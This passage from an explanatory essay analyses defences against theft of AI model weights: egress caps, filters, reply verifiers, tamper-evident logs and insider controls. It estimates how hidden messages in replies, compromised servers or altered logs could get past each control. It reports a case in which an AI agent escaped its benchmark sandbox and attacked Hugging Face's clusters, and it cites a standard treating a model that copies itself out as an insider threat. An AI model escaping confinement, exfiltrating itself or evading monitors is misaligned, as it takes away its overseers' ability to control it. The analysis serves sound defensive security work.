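Models have grown more slowly than it assumed. It expected GPT-6 to take up 100 terabytes, but Grok-5, at its reported 6 trillion parameters, would take up 6 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Only one figure in the table is smaller than that. If a thief can manage with 2 bits per parameter, the model shrinks to 1.5 terabytes, which is only slightly more than that figure.

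The comparison is slightly biased against the 2024 argument, which concerned only a developer's best model, because Google's total covers all its models. The cheap ones may well produce most of the text. If the best model produced a tenth of it, every figure in the table would fall tenfold, and two of the four cells would fall below 1.5 terabytes. The other two would still be about 10 times that smaller target or about equal to it, so the answer depends on figures that only the developer has.

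For a popular service, the premise has probably failed with the compression available today. It may hold for an expensive model with limited use.

### When a cap can give a guarantee

An egress cap guarantees protection only if everything it lets through during the model's useful life is smaller than the smallest copy worth stealing. This can be turned into a daily allowance. For a 6-trillion-parameter model that stays valuable for one year, with replies of a thousand tokens at 1.4 bits per token:

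| Smallest useful copy | Size | Daily allowance | Replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter | 1.5 TB | 4.1 GB | 23 million |
| 0.5 bits per parameter | 375 GB | 1 GB | 5.9 million |
| 0.1 bits per parameter | 75 GB | 0.2 GB | 1.2 million |

Even the last row allows enough replies for a model that only a developer's own staff use, since ten thousand employees could each receive nearly 120 a day. The first row might allow enough for a restricted release to selected customers. No row allows nearly enough to serve the public on the scale of Google's API.

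The guarantee can also fail if the developer overestimates the size of the smallest useful copy. Nobody has proved how far a model can be compressed before it stops being worth stealing, and a better compression method could appear after the developer has set the cap, so the developer needs a wide safety margin. The cap must also apply to the combined total from every site that holds the model, because a thief can take pieces from several sites and put them together.

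For a mass-market service, a cap can only delay a theft. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before people can react, leaks that take days or weeks and give security staff time to intervene, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. A loose cap can slow a leak from the first kind to the second, and strong verification may slow it further, to the third.

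How long the theft must be delayed depends on how far behind the thief is. Suppose a rival developer would need nine months to build an equally good model. A theft that takes six months still saves the rival three months, while one that takes a year saves it almost nothing. The rival's lag matters more than when the developer releases a replacement. For a criminal group that can't train models, the stolen model is useful to the extent that it is better than the best model anyone can download by the time the theft is complete.

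Frequent releases help because a thief partway through copying one model may have to start again with the next. But developers often make a new version by training an old one further, so the pieces already stolen might remain useful. Some dangers also outlast a model's commercial value. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon, for example, can still do so after a better one appears. A six-month delay may therefore protect a company's lead without doing much for public safety, unless society uses the time to prepare.

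### Keys and research ideas

All of these delays depend on the weights being large. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attack in which the thief copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected service, then needs only the decryption key from the main site. A 256-bit key would fit in 3,200 tokens even at the verifier's limit of 0.08 bits per token. One account receiving ten pages a day would receive the whole key in about half a day.

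The defence is to prevent software on the inference server from ever reading the key. The researchers recommend keeping keys in protected hardware, restricting and recording every restoration of a backup, and changing keys when a model moves from training to service. Changing the key doesn't protect a backup the thief has already copied, because the old key still opens it. Backups therefore need the same protection as the live weights.

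Research ideas can be almost as small. At the verifier's limit, a training technique that fits in 2 kilobytes of code could leave in about 200 replies of a thousand tokens each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can learn such a technique from a glimpse of a screen, so it may not need to leave over the network. They count 44 ways of getting at these ideas, which are scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories.

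Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems have all of it. At the lower levels of protection, this mostly extends ordinary access rules. At the highest level, it could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, which would make research slower and less pleasant.

Those costs are much harder to justify than the cost of limiting how much data a cable can carry. But a developer that protects only the weights may still lose much of its lead, because a rival that learns how to train a comparable model doesn't need to steal them. The rival would still need chips, data and time for training, so a stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights.

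### Buying the model's answers

Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, so it requires neither the weights nor a break-in. The new model usually falls well short of the original, as Brown and colleagues note, but distillation can save a great deal of research and computing.

In a joint advisory on distillation, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this since at least late 2024. They say the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale here and to the use of restricted models in breach of the providers' terms.

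The advisory's dates seem approximate at best. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. This doesn't undermine the general accusation, which fits with Anthropic's own report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

An egress cap is useless here because five billion tokens take up only 10 gigabytes uncompressed, a small fraction of a terabyte-sized weight file, and all of them are part of replies that customers have paid for. A perplexity filter would not flag them, and a verifier would confirm that the model had written them correctly.

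The useful defences involve monitoring customers instead. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies spread their requests across official interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also used grey-market intermediaries called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. Providers should also share what they find, because each one may see only part of a campaign.

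A more contentious recommendation is to alter replies to suspected accounts slightly, to make the replies less useful for training. A provider that suspected an honest customer by mistake would be giving that customer worse answers without saying so. The agencies also say that the companies already test the quality of replies to detect such countermeasures.

Watching accounts should also help against weight theft. In the formula's text-only case with 32-fold compression, accomplices collecting hidden messages need hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than the "billions" in the advisory. A provider that can find distillation campaigns therefore has a good chance of noticing accounts on the scale needed to steal weights through replies.

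## What changes when only some machines are compromised?

How long a theft takes also depends on how much of the site the attacker controls. Attackers usually start with little access and try to gain more, so a developer needs to know which controls still work at each stage.

The running example in this section is a hypothetical site with 1,000 inference servers that together send 500 million replies a day, each 1,000 tokens long. Uncompressed, the replies total 1 terabyte a day, or 1 gigabyte per server. The thief wants a 1-terabyte model but would accept a copy compressed eightfold, to 125 gigabytes.

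### User accounts only

An attacker who has only customer accounts can't read the weights but can still use the model's replies for distillation. The cap, the filter and the verifier do little to prevent this, because every reply is genuine. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets of the six Chinese companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation.

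Replies also reveal a little about the weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the exact final layer of a language model through its public interface. Recovering the rest would be far harder. A commenter beneath Karvonen's 2024 post estimated the minimum effort by assuming that each token reveals about one bit. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each would then take 16 trillion tokens, and generating them would need roughly as much computing as training the model. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, this would cost $160 million. No known method comes close to this minimum, so a thief with that much money would do better to train a model.

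### A few inference servers

Once the attacker controls a server that holds the weights, a cap on the whole site may protect very little. Suppose the developer sets the cap at 1.5 terabytes a day to leave room for busy days, and 500 gigabytes of that goes unused on an ordinary day. A single hacked server could use that 500 gigabytes with a connection of less than 50 megabits per second. It would finish sending out the full copy of the weights in two days, or the compressed copy in six hours, and the site's total would never exceed the cap.

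A limit on each machine fixes most of this. If each server can send at most 1.5 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 667 days for the full copy and 83 days for the compressed one. The limit has to be enforced outside the server, for example in the server's network switch, or the attacker will remove it.

The thief might then pass the weights to other machines and use their allowances too. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend limits on transfers inside the site as well as at its edge. Some machines need exceptions. A storage server has to send all the weights to an inference server when that server starts up, and servers that share a model too large for one of them need fast links to each other. The developer can restrict large transfers to those routes.

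Rinberg and colleagues also recommend that every message leaving an inference server match an incoming request. A hacked server then can't start a transfer to an arbitrary address. The attacker needs an accomplice to send it requests, and a maximum reply length prevents a single reply from containing the whole weight file.

This rule does more than it first appears to, because accomplices can't normally choose which server answers them. Suppose they buy 1% of the service's output, or 5 million replies a day, and the site spreads requests evenly. Each altered reply carries 1.4 hidden bits per token, the earlier estimate for chatbot text that still looks normal. The compressed copy then needs about 714 million altered replies:

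| Hacked servers | Altered replies reaching accomplices each day | Time for the 125 GB copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | about 390 years |
| 10 | 50,000 | about 39 years |
| 100 | 500,000 | about 4 years |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 143 days |

The theft times assume that requests are spread evenly across the servers. Services often keep a conversation on one server so that it can reuse earlier calculations, so accomplices who reached a hacked server could stay on it. An attacker who also controlled the machine that assigns requests could send all the accomplices to one hacked server. Even then, that server produces only 500,000 replies a day, so the theft would take nearly four years.

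The filter is also most useful in this case, as Karvonen argued, because the developer can compare a suspicious server with honest ones. The verifier is most useful here too, if the developer groups its results by server. If ten hacked servers alter a tenth of their replies, the abnormal replies make up only 0.1% of the site's total but 10% of the total from those ten servers.

Rinberg and colleagues say no single way of grouping results is right for every theft. A thief could use everything sent to one customer, the first token of replies to many customers, or everything from one chip. The developer should therefore group the same results in several ways. It can then cut the allowance of a suspicious machine or account in proportion to its suspicious tokens, or take the machine out of service for inspection. A site with 1,000 servers can keep working if false alarms take a few out of service.

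### How long a break-in stays small

The first rows of that table may describe only the early hours of an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, discovered an intrusion that had started on one machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing worker. The intruder then took control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend.

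The intruder was an AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identifies it as an OpenAI model that had broken out of its confined test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and carried out the attack without human direction.

The case is weak evidence of how well a guarded inference site would hold up, because the attack came through a system that processes strangers' files. But it shows how quickly a partial compromise can spread when one machine stores passwords for others. A per-machine limit that would delay a thief for months gives much less protection if the thief controls most of the site within days.

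The speed of the response therefore matters as much as the limit. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. Its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands, so they ran an open model on their own machines. An AI developer has its own models, but it should check before an emergency that they will process such commands.

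### Spreading the theft

A thief who controls many machines can take a small piece of the weights from each. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, well within a daily limit of 1.5 gigabytes. The limit on each machine therefore can't replace the limit on the whole site.

Spreading the theft across more servers also gives the developer more chances to find a hacked one. Suppose an inspection of a server's software has only a 1% chance of revealing the tampering. With one hacked server, the thief will probably escape detection. With 500, the chance that inspections reveal at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. This assumes that the inspections succeed or fail independently. If the thief hides the tampering somewhere the inspection never covers, the developer will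 miss all 500.

Statistical checks on the replies become less effective when a thief spreads the same total leak over more machines. If the thief doubles the number of compromised machines, each one shows half as many extra mismatches. When the excess is small, the evidence from each machine is roughly proportional to the square of the excess, so it falls to about a quarter, and the total from all the machines falls by about half. But spreading out makes the thief easier to find by inspecting the servers, so a developer needs both kinds of check.

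### How many replies to check

The verifier can check a small random sample of replies. If the thief alters 1% of replies, the chance that *n* checks all land on honest ones is 0.99ⁿ, so about 460 checks give a 99% chance of examining at least one altered reply. That number is the same whether the site sends a million replies or a billion.

| Share of replies altered | Checks for a 99% chance of examining one |
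|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | about 460 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 |

Someone stealing a whole model has almost no chance of avoiding the sample. Stealing the compressed copy requires 714 million altered replies, and a verifier that checked one in 10,000 replies at random would examine about 71,000 of them.

One altered reply isn't enough to detect a theft, because many honest replies also contain mismatches. The developer needs to examine many altered replies before a pattern appears. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a 99% chance of examining at least 100 altered replies requires 12,460 checks. The same formula gives about 108,000 checks for 1,000 altered replies, which is still only 0.02% of a day's output at the example site.

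Even a large sample of replies can miss a thief if the alarm is too tolerant. The monitor that accumulates evidence over many replies tolerated an event in up to 5.6% of honest replies, even if that event never appeared during calibration. If the thief alters 1% of replies, such an event will occur in at most about 1% of the sample, so the evidence will not tend to grow. To catch a thief who alters so few replies, the developer has to calibrate the monitor on far more honest replies.

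Random checks may also deter people who have something to lose. Rinberg and colleagues compare them to the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which inmates could never tell whether the guard was watching. An employee or a customer with a verified identity might hesitate, but a foreign intelligence service using false accounts has less to fear. If the thief can take everything at once, there is also no time to react.

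### All the inference servers

When the attacker controls every inference server, the limits on individual machines add up to the site's total and give no further protection. The site-wide cap still works because it doesn't depend on any of those servers, but a loose cap delays the theft only briefly. At 1.5 terabytes a day, a thief who could use the entire outgoing stream would have the compressed copy of the weights in two hours.

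The rule of one reply per request prevents that, because the thief can use only the replies that accomplices receive. If the accomplices buy 1% of the output, the theft takes 143 days. The verifier's limit of about 0.08 bits per token would extend the theft to nearly seven years, if the verifier worked as well on a live service as it did in the 2025 tests.

The filter has no honest servers left for comparison, only records from before the break-in, so it will catch little beyond crude encoding.

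The developer also has to keep the attacker from reaching the verifier by the same route. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on a separate set of machines with almost no network connection. A cheaper option is to run a version of the code from before the break-in, but that works only if the developer has dated the break-in correctly.

### The exit, the logs or the verifier

The next step for an attacker is to take over one of the guards, and the effect depends on which.

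An attacker who controls the only exit device can send out as much as the cable will carry. The verifier would not catch this because it examines only the replies in the log. Several independent counters make such a takeover harder, and a slow cable limits how fast data can leave.

If the attacker controls the logs, the cap still works, and so does a filter that reads the traffic directly. The verifier doesn't, because the attacker can write false records or alter true ones afterwards. Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence against later alteration:

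1. The logging device calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, of every record and signs it with a key that no other machine has.
2. It combines the fingerprints in a structure called a Merkle tree, so that changing any record changes the fingerprint at the top.
3. Other systems keep copies of the fingerprints they have seen and periodically check that the log still contains them.

The attacker would also have to hack all those systems to rewrite an old record without leaving a trace. The scheme can't correct a record that was false from the start, so the developer needs a second device that reads outgoing replies independently and compares them with the log.

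A hacked verifier can falsely report that everything matches. The cap, the filter and the separate cap on the verifier's own output still work. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several verifiers under separate teams. A developer could also alter a few replies to test whether each verifier reports them.

### An insider who can change the rules

A person who can edit the exit's settings can weaken its controls while every device keeps working as configured. They can raise the cap, loosen the filter, exempt one server from logging or approve a new destination for traffic.

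Against a malicious insider, the protections that remain are the ones that person can't change alone. A slow cable, for example, limits the transfer rate until someone replaces it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests splitting the cryptographic key for sensitive operations between two people, so that neither can act alone. The US government guidance it reproduces recommends rotating these duties to make collusion harder, but warns about requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response. A sensible arrangement would let any one guard lower the cap on outgoing data or cut the network link, but require two people and a waiting period to loosen any restriction.

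The insider may also be an AI system. The SL5 Standard counts a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. According to the standard, the defences against foreign states are expected to cover much of this threat, but its first version has no measures specific to AI insiders. A developer that lets AI agents administer its network should at least keep them from changing the exit's rules.

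| What the attacker controls | Cap | Filter | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts only | Weights already out of reach; no help against distillation | Same | Same |
| A few inference servers | Works, but needs limits per machine | Works best, by comparison with honest servers | Works, with results grouped by machine |
| All inference servers | Works, but only delays theft if loose | Catches crude encoding only | Works, within its measured limits |
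| Exit device as well | Fails, apart from other counters or a slow cable | Fails for traffic that bypasses it | Fails for unlogged traffic |
| Logs as well | Works | Works if it reads traffic directly | Fails |
| Verifier as well | Works | Works | Fails unless another verifier is intact |
| The exit's rules | Only physical limits remain | Fails | Works only if other people run it and the logs |

### How the risks combine

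Physical security and network security block different ways out. A thief needs only one, so the chances of getting past each roughly add. The cap and the monitoring protect the same way out, so a thief has to beat both, and the chances of beating each multiply.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone carries the weights out of the building. On the network side, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of taking over the inference servers, then a 10% chance of getting past the cap, then a 20% chance of escaping the monitoring. These figures are invented, but they show the arithmetic:

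- Network risk: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%
- Total risk: 1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%, or about 6%

Halving the network risk lowers the total to about 5.5%, and removing it still leaves 5%. Halving the physical risk lowers the total to about 3.5%, so this developer should spend its next dollar on guards and searches. For a public service with a cap too loose to stop anyone, the network risk is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 10%, so better monitoring would help more than stronger physical security.

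The cap and the monitoring can also strengthen each other, because a slower theft leaves more days on which to detect it. With a 1% chance of detection each day, the 188-day theft from Brown and colleagues' formula would succeed 15% of the time. Halving the cap would extend the theft to 376 days and reduce its chance of success to about 2%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a slower theft is harder to notice on any given day.

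### When one cause defeats several layers

Multiplying the layers' chances of failure is valid only if each chance assumes that the earlier layers have already failed. Otherwise, the result can be far too low when one event defeats several layers. For example, an attacker might steal an administrator account that controls both the cap and the monitoring.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed in the 1970s for safety systems in nuclear plants. Suppose each of two similar layers fails with probability *Q*, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that takes out both. The chance that both fail is then approximately

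((1 − β) × *Q*)² + β × *Q*

The squared part covers two separate failures, and the rest covers the shared one. With β at 10%:

| Chance that each layer fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

The shared cause matters more as the layers get better. In the last row, it makes a double failure about 100 times more likely. A third layer with the same weakness would barely help, because the stolen account would get an attacker through that one too.

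The same reasoning applies to the 6% example, although its two layers have different failure rates. If a tenth of the cap's failures come from an account that also disables the monitoring, the network risk rises from 1% to about 1.4%. If half of them do, it rises to about 2.9%. If the account also gives access to the inference servers, the thief needs only that account, so the network risk is at least the chance that the account is compromised.

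Engineers often set β at a few per cent for ordinary equipment, but those values describe accidental failures. An attacker looks for the weakness that machines share, so a developer should assume a higher value. Hugging Face's intruder, for example, collected credentials on one server and used them on several clusters.

The remedy is to find what the layers share and separate it. The exit, the logs and the verifier should have administrators, login systems and software updates separate from those of the inference servers. Using two suppliers, as the SL5 Standard requires for encryption between buildings, helps only if one stolen password can't reconfigure both devices. This separation takes staff time every day, which makes it tempting to put everything back under one account.

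### Using the model where it is

An attacker with full control inside can gain a great deal without moving the weights, most simply by running the model on the developer's own servers. If the attacker diverted 1% of the example site's capacity, the model could write 5 billion tokens a day for them. They could use it to find flaws in other companies' software, write attack programs or do research. The useful results might take up only a few kilobytes, too little for any practical cap on bulk data to stop.

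Secretly using a model without stealing its weights may become more valuable. The SL5 Standard predicts that the value of leading models will come increasingly from automated research inside the developer, more than from serving customers. A rival that could secretly use such a model for a month might gain much of what it wanted from stealing the weights.

The verifier can detect some of an attacker's changes. If the attacker removes the model's safety training or adds hidden instructions, the replies will differ from those of the trusted copy. The same check can expose tampering with answers sent to ordinary customers, such as a deliberate flaw in computer code. But if the attacker only switches off a separate safety filter, the model's replies will still match the trusted copy's. The verifier also will not examine work that stays inside the site, because that work never enters the log.

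To find hidden work, the developer can compare how hard the processors are running with the number of replies in the log. Brown and colleagues warn that resource use in AI inference varies a lot, which could conceal an intruder's activity. An intruder who diverts 1% of capacity might well go unnoticed within the normal variation, but a diversion of 20% should be noticeable. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought a developer could make it hard to continue such misuse without eventually being detected, but did not find the available ideas for preventing it outright very compelling.

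A chip that uses confidential computing can keep the weights unreadable and still process any prompt that a hacked server sends it. To prevent that, the chip would have to accept only requests signed by a machine outside the attacker's control.

The developer can still end misuse in place by shutting down the affected servers, which makes it less harmful than theft in one important respect.
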